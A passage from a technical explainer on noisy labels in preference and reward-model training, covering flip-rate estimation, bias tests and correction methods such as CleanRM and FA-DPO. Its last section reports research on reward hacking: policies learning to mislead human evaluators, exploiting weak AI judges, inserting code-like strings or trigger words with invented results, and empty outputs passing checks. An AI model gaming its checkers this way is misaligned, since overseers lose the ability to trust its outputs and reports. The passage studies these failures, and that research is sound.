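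Flip rates also vary by subject. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60 to 65 percent of the errors made by its three best small judges were wrong answers accepted as correct. The correct answers that the judges rejected were concentrated in general reasoning and in competition mathematics, where some solutions used unusual notation.

A single flip rate can make a bias of this kind worse. Suppose formatted and plain responses are each better half the time. Raters err on 10 percent of pairs when the formatted response is better and on 30 percent when the plain one is, so the average flip rate is 0.20. The formatted response wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60 percent of the observed comparisons. Correcting with ε = 0.20 raises this to (0.60 − 0.20)/0.60 = 67 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent. The team can fix this by treating "formatted is better" and "plain is better" as two classes, each with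 its own error rate. The corrected rate is then (0.60 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 50 percent.

Annotators who favor a feature such as length are not necessarily making errors. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about 66 percent of annotators' above-chance preference for better outputs was associated with length, but the better outputs were also usually longer. The team therefore has to compare error rates on verified pairs rather than count how often annotators choose the longer response.

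### The test in order

Before looking at any errors, the team lists the features it will check, such as length, formatting, tone, subject, presentation order and the rater's identity. To detect a bias towards longer responses, it should record whether the truly better response in each pair is the longer one. Grouping pairs by the average length of their two responses would mix pairs where the bias favours the correct label with pairs where it favours the wrong one.

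A feature must not depend on the label being tested. In the HelpSteer3 comparison, the final labels agreed 100 percent with the annotations that had produced them at every strength of preference, so the check could not detect errors. A reward model's margin has a similar problem if the model was trained on the labels being tested.

The team then splits the trusted subset by each feature and compares the flip rates. Suppose the 1,000 verified pairs from earlier, with their 200 reversals, divide by length as follows:

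| | Pairs | Reversals | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answers** | 500 | 25 | 0.05 |
| **Long answers** | 500 | 175 | 0.35 |
| **All** | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |

If both groups really had a rate of 0.20, the standard error of the difference would be

√[0.20 × 0.80 × (1/500 + 1/500)] = 0.025.

The observed difference of 0.30 is about 12 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Verifier mistakes might, if the verifiers also find long answers difficult. By the earlier formula for these mistakes, verifiers would have to misjudge a third of the long pairs to produce the whole difference. Having senior judges settle a sample of pairs from each group would show whether that error rate is plausible.

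After comparing groups, the team fits a logistic regression of reversals on all the features together:

log[ε(x) / (1 − ε(x))] = b₀ + b₁ × (long answers) + b₂ × (technical subject) + …

With length as the only predictor, b₁ is 2.33, so the odds of an error are about ten times higher for long pairs. But the cause may be the subject rather than the length. Suppose 85 percent of the long pairs and 10 percent of the short ones are technical, and raters err on 41 percent of technical pairs and 1 percent of the others, whatever their length. The error rates would still be 0.35 for long pairs and 0.05 for short ones. In the full regression, b₁ would then be close to zero and b₂ would be large, and the team should group its data by subject. If several pairs share a prompt, the standard errors have to allow for correlated mistakes.

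### Power, multiple comparisons and unknown features

With 500 pairs in each group and rates around 0.20, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 7 points. If only 100 of the 1,000 pairs are long, the difference must be about 12 points to be detected as reliably. Detecting a difference of 3.65 points would take about 1,900 pairs per group. A team that finds no significant difference should report the confidence interval, because there may still be a large difference.

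Close pairs make testing harder. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows that careful and careless annotators look alike when most comparisons are close. On pairs that split opinion 90–10, a careful annotator matches an expert's independent choice 82 percent of the time, and a random guesser 50 percent. On pairs that split opinion 55–45, the careful annotator's rate falls to 50.5 percent, while the guesser's stays at 50 percent.

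Checking many features also produces false alarms. With 20 independent features and no real differences, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 percent threshold is 64 percent. Dividing the threshold by 20 keeps this risk below 5 percent, but raises the detectable difference in the example from 7 to about 10 points, though the length difference would still pass easily.

With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that AI judges repeat their verdicts so consistently that almost every test would count as a bias on significance alone, so it also required a minimum effect. The median 2026 judge showed a bias in 6 of the 12 tests when the minimum was 2 points and in 3 when it was 10 points. For flip rates, the minimum should depend on how much the difference would change the corrected preferences, so rates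 such as 0.18 and 0.22 hardly justify separate corrections.

The team can look for features that nobody listed by clustering similar pairs, as Wei and colleagues did with images. It can also train a model on part of the trusted subset to predict reversals, then test it on the rest. If the predictions beat chance, the error rate varies with something in the data. These checks can still miss small groups. If 2 percent of the dataset has a flip rate of 0.80, a sample of 1,000 pairs will contain about 20 from that group, and their 16 or so errors will be hard to recognise among 200 errors in total.

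### What happens with an average rate

Suppose the team ignores the difference and corrects every pair with ε = 0.20. The table shows the results for pairs whose better response is certain, so the correct answer is always 1. It also includes a group with 55 percent of its labels wrong.

| | Actual flip rate | Observed probability | Recovered with ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answers** | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
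| **Long answers** | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| **Mostly wrong labels** | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Correcting with the average flip rate is too strong for short answers and too weak for long ones. The errors are easier to see in the margins when preferences are less certain. If 80 percent of people truly prefer the better response in both groups, both margins should be 1.39. Without correction, they are 1.21 for short answers and 0.36 for long ones. With the average rate, they become 2.94 and 0.62. The margin for long answers is closer to 1.39, but the margin for short answers is now far too high, and the gap between the two groups has grown from 0.85 to 2.32.

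The general error in the robust DPO (rDPO) loss is simple to calculate. If a pair has flip rate ε(x) and the team uses ε, the average corrected loss differs from the clean loss by

[ε(x) − ε] Δ / (1 − 2ε),

where Δ is the margin in favour of the truly better response. This is −0.25Δ for short answers and +0.25Δ for long ones. The errors cancel across the dataset if the margins in the two groups are equal. But a large model can tell short answers from long ones, so it can lower its loss by widening the margins on short pairs and shrinking them on long ones.

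When flip rates rise with ambiguity, correcting every label with a single rate exaggerates clear preferences and understates close ones, although it usually preserves the ranking. Errors that favour a particular feature do more harm, because the model can learn to reward the feature itself.

### Groups in which most labels are wrong

In the group with 55 percent wrong labels, the model learns the reversed preference, and no assumed rate below one half corrects this. Raising the assumed rate makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, with the recovered probability for the better response falling from 0.45 without correction to 0.42 with ε = 0.20 and 0.25 with ε = 0.40. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help either, because the majority of three independent labels would be wrong 57 percent of the time.

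A strong bias can easily create such a group. One of the AI judges in *Judging the Judges* chose the formatted response 97 percent of the time. If the formatted response were truly better in 57 percent of pairs, the rate at which the two people chose it, the plain response would be better in the other 43 percent. The judge chose the plain response in only 3 percent of pairs, so it would be wrong on at least 93 percent of the pairs in which the plain response was better.

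Correcting with the true flip rate of 0.55 recovers the preference, since (0.45 − 0.55)/(1 − 1.10) = 1. Xu and colleagues show that when the estimated rate for a pair exceeds one half, the gradient of the forward loss reverses and the model learns from the opposite label. But a rate this close to one half must be estimated precisely. About 380 verified pairs from the group would only give an estimate of 0.55 ± 0.05, which barely rules out 0.50, so relabelling or dropping the group is usually safer.

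By the same reasoning as the Clothing1M test, it is a warning sign if a reward model matches too many held-out labels. If 20 percent of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a model that always picks the truly better response will match 80 percent of them. A reward model that matches 85 percent of held-out labels must be predicting the wrong label on at least 5 percent of pairs, so it has probably learned a bias that the raters share. This check can't detect flip rates that differ between groups but stay below one half. In the example with short and long answers, the best possible match is still 80 percent.

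### Why noisy labels alone don't reveal the rates

Suppose the observed labels for a pair favour response A 74 percent of the time. The true split could be 90–10 with a flip rate of 0.20, 74–26 with no errors, or 100–0 with a flip rate of 0.26. If every pair can have its own flip rate, each pair adds two unknowns but only one observable probability. More pairs don't help unless the team assumes something about how the flip rates are related.

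Liu (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, gives a similar example for pointwise labels and proves that two labels per input are still not enough. The same pairs of labels could come from an input with a 70 percent chance of being good and two error rates of 20 percent, or from one with an 80 percent chance and error rates of 24.2 and 7 percent. Three labels are enough if they are independent given the input and its true label, and if the error rates don't make them uninformative. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, also find that two classes need three labels per input. Their formula is 2C − 1 labels for C classes, so 100 classes would need 199.

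These results have limits for preferences. They identify the rates only up to swapping the classes, so labels that are 55 percent wrong look the same as labels that are 45 percent wrong with the other response as the winner. The team therefore has to assume that most labels are right, which fails in the groups that do the most damage. The three labels must also refer to the same true label, and labels from different raters don't if each rater has their own preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when two explanations imply the same overall split, any test based on single anonymous choices will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

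Some methods take the extra labels from similar examples, which can work well for images. Liu cites a study that compared the true class of each image with those of its two nearest neighbours. All three matched for over 99 percent of images when the features came from a network trained on clean labels, and for roughly 80 percent when the network was trained on noisy labels. Preference pairs are less suitable because a single wrong step can change which of two nearly identical answers is better.

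A trusted subset contains both the true and observed labels, so the team can count errors within any well-sampled group and see whether its flip rate is above or below one half. The team still can't measure a separate rate for each pair, because one observed label is either right or wrong. Estimates are also less precise for smaller groups. Dividing 1,000 verified pairs equally among 20 groups leaves 50 in each, and an estimated flip rate of 0.20 would have a margin of error of 0.11.

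## Estimating a separate flip rate for each example

The simplest remedy for uneven flip rates is to split the dataset into groups and correct each group with its own rate. In the earlier example, raters reversed 5 percent of the labels on short answers and 35 percent on long ones. If 80 percent of people prefer the better response in both groups, the labels favor it in 77 percent of short-answer comparisons and 59 percent of long-answer comparisons. Correcting each group separately recovers 80 percent in both, since (0.77 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.80 and (0.59 − 0.35)/0.30 = 0.80.

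### One matrix per group

For pointwise labels, each group gets its own ρ0 and ρ1, and therefore its own matrix T. The groups can also be annotators. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) mentions Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that gives each annotator one reliability.

The main drawback of separate flip rates is that they require more verified labels. By the earlier formula, measuring the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) to within 10 percent takes about 680 verified pairs at a single flip rate of 0.20. With separate rates, it takes about 90 short pairs and 3,880 long ones. Nearly all the extra labels are for the long pairs, which are noisier and therefore have a larger factor. If the team verifies only 500 long pairs, the margin of error on their flip rate is 0.042, and the factor could be from 2.6 to 4.6.

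For small groups, the team can pull each rate towards the overall one. Suppose 20 of 50 verified pairs in a group are reversed, the overall rate is 0.20, and the team gives the overall rate the weight of 50 pairs. The estimate is then (20 + 0.20 × 50)/100 = 0.30 instead of 0.40. A logistic regression of reversals on features, which the previous section used as a test, also pools information across pairs. The team can use its predictions as ε(x), the flip rate for pair x.

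### How CleanRM predicts the rates

*CleanRM* replaces the groups with a neural network that predicts ρ0(x) and ρ1(x) for each output x. The team needs a large set with observed labels and a small clean set with true labels. The clean outputs don't need observed labels.

The method computes a recovered label from each observed label, 1 or 0, using the backward-corrected reward formula. It subtracts ρ0(x) from the observed label and divides the result by 1 − ρ0(x) − ρ1(x). In the running example, an observed "good" becomes 1.154 and an observed "bad" becomes −0.385.

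The method then uses optimal transport to compare the recovered labels with the clean set. Each noisy output is like a pile of sand and each clean output is like a hole, with just enough sand to fill the holes. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each pile to each hole, and each route has a cost per unit of sand. Optimal transport finds the plan with the lowest total cost, and that total measures how different the two sets are.

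In CleanRM, the price of moving noisy output i to clean output j is

C_ij = ℓ(recovered label of i, true label of j) + ‖z(x_i) − z(x_j)‖²,

where ℓ measures the difference between the labels and z(x) is the language model's numerical representation of the prompt and response. The method rescales both terms within each batch. The label term alone would compare only the overall mix of labels in the two sets. With the distance term, the plan prefers to match each output to similar ones. Training adjusts the predicted rates to lower the cost of the cheapest plan.

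The reward model then trains on the backward-corrected loss, using each output's own flip rates. If both rates are 0.02, the loss for an observed "good" is 1.02 L(good) − 0.02 L(bad), which is almost the same as the ordinary loss.

### What a clean set without observed labels can identify

Suppose 60 percent of a group of similar outputs are truly good, according to the clean set, and 64 percent have the observed label "good". These percentages give one equation for two unknown flip rates, so more than one pair of rates fits. For example, ρ0 = 0.25 and ρ1 = 0.10 fit, since 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.64, and so do ρ0 = 0.10 and ρ1 = 0, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.64.

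CleanRM's proof of identifiability avoids this problem with a strong assumption. The transport plan must match each output only to very close neighbours, which must include both truly good and truly bad outputs. The recovered labels must also match the true ones within each class separately. In the running example, truly good outputs have an average observed label of 0.90, so their average recovered label is (0.90 − 0.25)/0.65 = 1, which matches their true label. If the predictor had predicted ρ1 = 0.20, the average would be 0.65/0.55 = 1.18, and the mismatch would reveal the mistake. The two flip rates must also add up to less than 1.

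This assumption will often fail. An obviously bad answer has no truly good neighbours. Two mathematical solutions may be almost identical even though one contains a sign error, and swapping their labels would then incur only a small penalty.

The algorithm also differs from the proof in that it puts individual observed labels into the recovery formula, whereas the proof uses the average observed label for each true class. A recovered label is never below 1 for an observed "good" and never above 0 for an observed "bad", so predicting errors can only move it further from both possible true labels. For example, if an observed "bad" is recovered as −0.385, its squared distances from 0 and 1 are 0.15 and 1.92, compared with 0 and 1 without correction. With squared differences and no rescaling, predicting no errors would therefore always give the lowest loss. Rescaling within batches can change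 this, and the experiments suggest that the predicted rates are useful, but the proof doesn't explain why.

Counting errors in a trusted subset that keeps its observed labels avoids the problem.

### CleanRM's results

The researchers also tested reduced versions of CleanRM on the benchmark described earlier, in which 5 percent of the training data stays clean. For HelpSteer, this clean subset contains fewer than 2,000 outputs. The table gives R² on clean test data.

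| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One global rate, backward correction | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Separate rates, backward correction (CleanRM) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate flip rate for each example accounts for most of the improvement over a single global rate. The comparison is slightly unfair because the global version also had to use the same rate for both kinds of error. But this restriction probably explains little of the gap, since gold loss correction allows two different global rates and did about as well as the single rate.

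CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error on every dataset, but not the lowest mean absolute error. On HelpSteer its mean absolute error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for NDX, a competing method. This matters little to a team that wants probabilities, because absolute error favours predictions of 0 or 1 even when the answer is uncertain.

On UltraFeedback, the benefit of adding clean labels levelled off at about 60 percent of the clean set. More clean labels made almost no difference with 5 percent noise but clearly helped with 15 percent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the method kept R² above 0.80 with 20 percent noise and only a fifth of the clean set.

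The researchers then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies with GRPO for 20 steps. They tested the policies on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each score is the share of responses that DeepSeek-V4 Flash judged safe. TrainRef was the strongest competing method with access to clean labels.

| Reward model | Qwen3 8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN | Llama 3.1 8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
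|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| TrainRef | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

Better reward models therefore led to safer policies. But the judge counted every refusal as safe, and the tests contained no harmless requests, so some of the gain could come from a general tendency to refuse. The comparison also lacks a reward model trained entirely on clean labels, which would show how much of the performance lost to noisy labels CleanRM recovered.

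These results may not carry over to ordinary label errors. The simulated errors followed a reward model's predictions, and a similar network can probably learn that pattern more easily than real raters' mistakes. CleanRM also covers only pointwise labels, and the researchers leave preference pairs to future work.

### FA-DPO: modelling the flip rate of a pair

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), by Xu and colleagues, handles pairs and uses no trusted labels. It predicts the flip rate with a logistic regression:

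ε(x) = σ(ω · h(x) + ω₀),

where h(x) is a list of features and ω contains their weights. There are six features, namely the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. The loss is the forward loss with ε(x) in place of ε.

Training starts with ordinary DPO as a warm-up. It then alternates between the flip model and the policy, updating one for some batches while the other stays fixed.

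All six features stay the same if the two responses are swapped, so the model can learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ a lot, but not that raters wrongly favour the longer response. In the earlier example, raters erred on 10 percent of pairs when the formatted response was better and on 30 percent when the plain one was. Even with formatting as a feature, a flip model of this form would predict 20 percent for both and would not correct the bias.

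Without trusted labels, the policy itself serves as the verifier. Take a group of similar pairs in which the policy favours one response by a margin of 2, which means a probability of 88 percent. Even if no labels were wrong, 12 percent of them should contradict the policy's ranking. If 27 percent do, the best-fitting flip rate is

ε = (0.27 − 0.12)/(1 − 2 × 0.12) = 0.20.

This is the earlier correction for verifier mistakes, but it uses the policy's own uncertainty instead of a measured error rate, so it is correct only if the policy's probabilities are accurate.

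Xu and colleagues prove that the policy's loss has the correct minimum if the flip rates are correct, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy's preference probabilities are correct. Neither proof covers training that starts with both wrong. In practice, the method relies on networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. The flip model also has only seven parameters, which prevents it from explaining away every label separately.

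The experiments confirm that the warm-up improves accuracy. With 20 percent of labels flipped in HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with improved chosen responses, accuracy was 77 to 85 percent without a warm-up and 97 to 99 percent with one, depending on how often the method alternated.

The next table shows results for Pythia 1B, a small language model. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the policy ranks correctly, and win rate is how often its responses beat those of its starting version. The column headings give the share of training labels that the researchers flipped.

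| Dataset and method | Accuracy, 0% | 20% | 40% | Win rate, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback, rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 69.8 |
| HH_Golden, DPO | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 | 87.0 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| HH_Golden, rDPO | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 | 77.3 | 53.6 | 54.1 |
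| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 88.7 | 82.9 | 78.6 |

FA-DPO's accuracy hardly falls even when 40 percent of labels are wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback at that noise level, FA-DPO's accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 65.0 percent for DPO.

The way the researchers added flips helps to explain this. They scored each pair with a logistic model of the same features and flipped every pair that scored above 0.8, so the labels were all reversed in one region of the feature space and untouched elsewhere. A flip model that finds this region can reverse those labels and recover nearly everything. The researchers made the task harder by giving the flip model only lengths, but real raters are unlikely to be wrong about every pair of a certain kind and right about the rest. The researchers had also removed UltraFeedback pairs with similar ratings, where people disagree most.

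Only the results without added flips show how well FA-DPO handles errors already in the data. In those results, its accuracy on UltraFeedback was 4.8 points higher than DPO's, but its win rate was no better, at 66.9 percent against 67.0 percent for DPO.

### PLC-DPO and CompassDPO

Two other methods use each pair's current margin to assess its label, without modelling why labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* gives each pair three weights, for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. It standardises the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high standardised margin raises the weight for a correct label, a low one raises the weight for a flip, and one near zero raises the weight for a tie. The loss is a weighted sum of L(Δ), L(−Δ) and a tie term, log(1 + e^|Δ|), which is smallest when the two responses have equal scores.

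Subtracting the average margin can make a pair count as evidence of a flip even when the model agrees with its label. For example, if margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 1 gets a standardised margin of −1. Luo and colleagues avoid this in their own method by rescaling the margins without subtracting the average.

With 20 percent of labels flipped, PLC-DPO gave an average flip weight of 0.47 to the flipped pairs and 0.20 to the others. The weights separate the two groups only partly and, according to the paper, are not calibrated probabilities. When trained on two fairly clean datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO showed no clear gain over DPO, winning 50.0 and 50.9 percent of comparisons. After the researchers flipped 30 percent of the labels, it won 72.3 and 69.5 percent of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data.

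*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which *PORT* (2026) cites under its earlier name, wDPO, mixes in the reversed loss for the few pairs in each batch whose labels most strongly contradict the model. Because L(Δ) − L(−Δ) = −Δ, it ranks these pairs by how negative their margins are. It starts the reversals after 30 percent of training and limits the average weight on reversed labels to 0.3. It also caps unusually high losses, which helped more than the reversals did. On PKU-SafeRLHF with 30 percent random flips, its win rate was 55.1 percent, against 41.8 percent for DPO. Raising the limits on reversals made performance worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to changing the labels of pairs that were only difficult or nearly tied.

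### When the model shares the raters' bias

Random flips are the easiest case for these methods because the model can learn the correct pattern from the majority of labels. If raters share a bias, the model learns the bias, so correct labels that contradict it look like mistakes.

The AI judge chose the formatted response 97 percent of the time, so after a warm-up on its labels, a policy that fits them exactly favours formatted responses by a margin of log(0.97/0.03) = 3.48. If the judge picked the plain response only when it was clearly better, all of its labels for plain responses are correct. But with an assumed flip rate of 0.20, the forward loss gives each of these labels an 11 percent chance of being correct, so they have almost no effect on training. A method that reverses suspicious labels turns them into further evidence for formatting.

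*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models are likely to learn errors that push in one direction, such as those of raters who share conditions and exposure. Even random errors can bias the margin. When Wu swapped half of the labels at random, which left nothing to learn about preferences, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.39 with length, up from 0.16 with the original labels.

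A similar loop occurs in reinforcement learning when training rewards the answer a model gives most often. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) shows that if the most common answer is wrong, the share of wrong rewards equals that answer's frequency plus the correct answer's frequency. If 60 percent of attempts give the same wrong answer and 30 percent are correct, 90 percent of the rewards are wrong.

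Delaying the correction avoids reversing labels based on weak early margins, but it also gives the model time to learn a shared bias. *PLC-DPO* finds that its flip weights predict fairly well where an independent reward model disagrees with the labels. This is some evidence that the weights don't just reflect errors peculiar to one policy. It can't rule out a preference for length or formatting that the policy and the reward model both learned from similar data. The paper also acknowledges that margins may mislead when the policy and its reference model share systematic errors.

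The limits remain even when the model is unbiased. Luo and colleagues prove that if correct and flipped labels are equally common, someone who knows the true preference probabilities will still misclassify a label with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|) for a pair with margin Δ. This is 10 percent when opinion splits 90–10 and 40 percent when it splits 60–40. Reliably finding every flip among 100,000 pairs would require margins of about 11.5 or more, far larger than those of most real preferences.

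### Separating errors from disagreement

A model with a separate flip rate for each example can also treat real disagreement as error, because the two can't be distinguished from noisy labels alone. For example, a 60–40 split with no errors produces the same noisy labels, on average, as a 90–10 split with a flip rate of 0.375. The model can replace the first with the second on contested pairs without changing its estimates for clear pairs.

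A team with a trusted subset can check predicted flip rates by sorting the verified pairs by predicted rate and counting the reversed labels among pairs with similar predictions. If the predictions average 0.35 for a group of 200 pairs but only 20 labels are reversed, the measured rate is 0.10 ± 0.04 and the predictions are far too high.

The same pairs provide an estimate of how often a label is wrong when a reward model's margin contradicts it. Suppose a reward model that did not train on the 1,000 verified pairs contradicts 250 of their labels, and the verifiers find that 110 of those labels are wrong. The other 90 errors are among the 750 labels the model agrees with. Reversing every contradicted label would fix 110 errors and create 140, raising the total from 200 to 230.

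Based on the counts, a contradicted label has a 44 percent chance of being wrong and a supported one has a 12 percent chance. The team can use these probabilities as weights, so the loss for a contradicted label is 0.56 L(Δ) + 0.44 L(−Δ). It can't use them as flip rates in the forward or backward correction, because they are conditioned on the observed label and those corrections require the probability of an error given the true preference.

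The team should repeat the count for each bias it suspects. Suppose that, among labels that the model contradicts, only 5 percent of those favouring the plain response are wrong, compared with 60 percent of those favouring the formatted one. The model then probably shares the raters' bias toward formatting, so its margin should be given little weight when it contradicts a label that favours plain text.

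## What happens when the trained model's outputs change

A policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so its later outputs can differ from the ones the team verified before training. The false positive rate ρ0 can then rise even if the people or programs that produce the labels do not change.

### How training raises the false positive rate

ρ0 is an average over the bad outputs that the policy writes:

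ρ0 = Σ_k (share of bad outputs that are of kind k) × (approval rate for kind k).

Training changes how common each kind of bad output is, which can change the flip rate ρ0 even if the checker stays the same. Suppose a checker approves 10 percent of plain bad outputs and 80 percent of persuasive ones. If 5 percent of bad outputs are persuasive at the start, the fraction of bad outputs it approves is ρ0 = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.135. If the persuasive share grows to 60 percent, ρ0 rises to 0.52.

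They will probably grow, because the policy earns more for them. With ρ1 = 0.10, the corrected reward formula for binary labels gives these averages:

| | Approval rate | Corrected with ρ0 = 0.135 | Corrected with ρ0 = 0.52 | Separate rate for persuasive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bad, persuasive** | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0 |
| **Bad, plain** | 0.10 | −0.05 | −1.11 | 0 |

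Updating the single flip rate to 0.52 after the change helps very little. The average reward for bad outputs returns to zero, but persuasive ones still get 0.74 and plain ones now get −1.11. Replacing a plain bad output with a persuasive bad one raises the reward seven eighths as much as replacing it with a good one, and shifting or rescaling all the rewards together can't change that fraction.

Only a flip rate specific to persuasive outputs removes the incentive. For these outputs, the team would use ρ0 = 0.80, which leaves a divisor of 0.10. An approval is then worth 2 and a rejection −8, so persuasive bad outputs average 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0. GRPO's normalisation doesn't cancel this correction, because outputs in the same group get different shifts and scales. But the training program has to recognise persuasive outputs, and the rewards are very noisy. If the real approval rate for persuasive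 bad outputs were 0.84 instead of 0.80, their average reward would be 0.40.

Cai and colleagues derive the general form of this bias. Their corrections assume that among outputs with the same true label, the checker's mistakes are unrelated to G, the direction that makes an output more likely. If the two are related, the average training step has an extra term, their covariance. Cai and colleagues suggest checking whether surface features that the policy can control predict the checker's decisions.

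The damage depends on whether the policy can find good outputs. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the output's average reward. The table shows the result for two prompts, using β = 0.1 and uncorrected rewards. For both prompts, 5 percent of the reference model's bad outputs are persuasive.

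| | Good before training | Good after | Persuasive and bad after | ρ0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy prompt** | 50% | 98% | 2% | 0.79 |
| **Hard prompt** | 0.1% | 5% | 93% | 0.79 |

ρ0 rises from 0.135 to 0.79 on both prompts, because plain bad outputs almost disappear. On the easy prompt this is harmless, since few bad outputs of any kind remain. On the hard prompt, the policy has mostly learned to persuade. A team therefore can't judge the damage from ρ0 alone and has to track the share of outputs that are truly good.

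### Evidence that error rates rise

The clearest evidence from human evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two language models with seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, with three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program.

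| Task and training reward | Evaluation error, before | After | False positive rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple software tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed correctness. Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the increase in those rates can't come from the trained model failing on different questions. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. Many of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. They were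 also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow.

These evaluators played no part in the training. The policy learned from an automatic substitute for human judgement, and what it learned also misled people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

AI judges can fail similarly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. One AI judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models rechecked its verdicts without influencing training. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated how many all three panel models rejected, weighting criteria by importance.

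With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel much more often before training, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

This share is the proportion of new approvals that are wrong, not ρ0, and it can rise simply because the policy runs out of real improvements. But results on an outside medical benchmark suggest that the answers did get worse. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

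Measuring ρ0 directly throughout training requires a task where every answer can be checked. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used decimal arithmetic and added errors to a perfect checker. In one experiment, the checker also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. The false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, after which almost every answer earned a reward and learning stalled.

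The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the final policy would be. When the researchers made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the final policy was worse. They suggest that one-sided errors push the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Gupta and Joshi also report results for versions of the checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off, ending at 64.3 percent. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented result, and its final accuracy was 0.6 percent. Training with a perfect checker gave a final accuracy of 85.6 percent.

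Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common a pattern is at the start and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. Common patterns led to collapse when they were associated with worse answers and to a plateau when they were associated with better ones. Rare patterns associated with worse answers tended to disappear, because correct answers without them received higher rewards. A small group with a high error rate is therefore not always dangerous.

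Policies also learn to exploit errors that nobody added on purpose. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to insert strings resembling increasingly complex code into its actions. The strings overwhelmed the AI judge, which accepted wrong results until the developers added a style check. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against an AI judge collapsed, and 88 percent of the wrong outputs that the judge accepted were empty.

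False positives don't always become more common during training. With the incomplete software tests described earlier, their rate did not rise over 800 steps, apparently because the policy had no easy way to produce more of them. For checkers that compare answers with a reference, Gupta and Joshi still regard rising error rates as a hypothesis. Their main evidence comes from a checker that has no reference answers. Its false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model writing the answers got stronger, but that test involved no reinforcement learning.

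### Over-optimization, corrupted rewards and coverage

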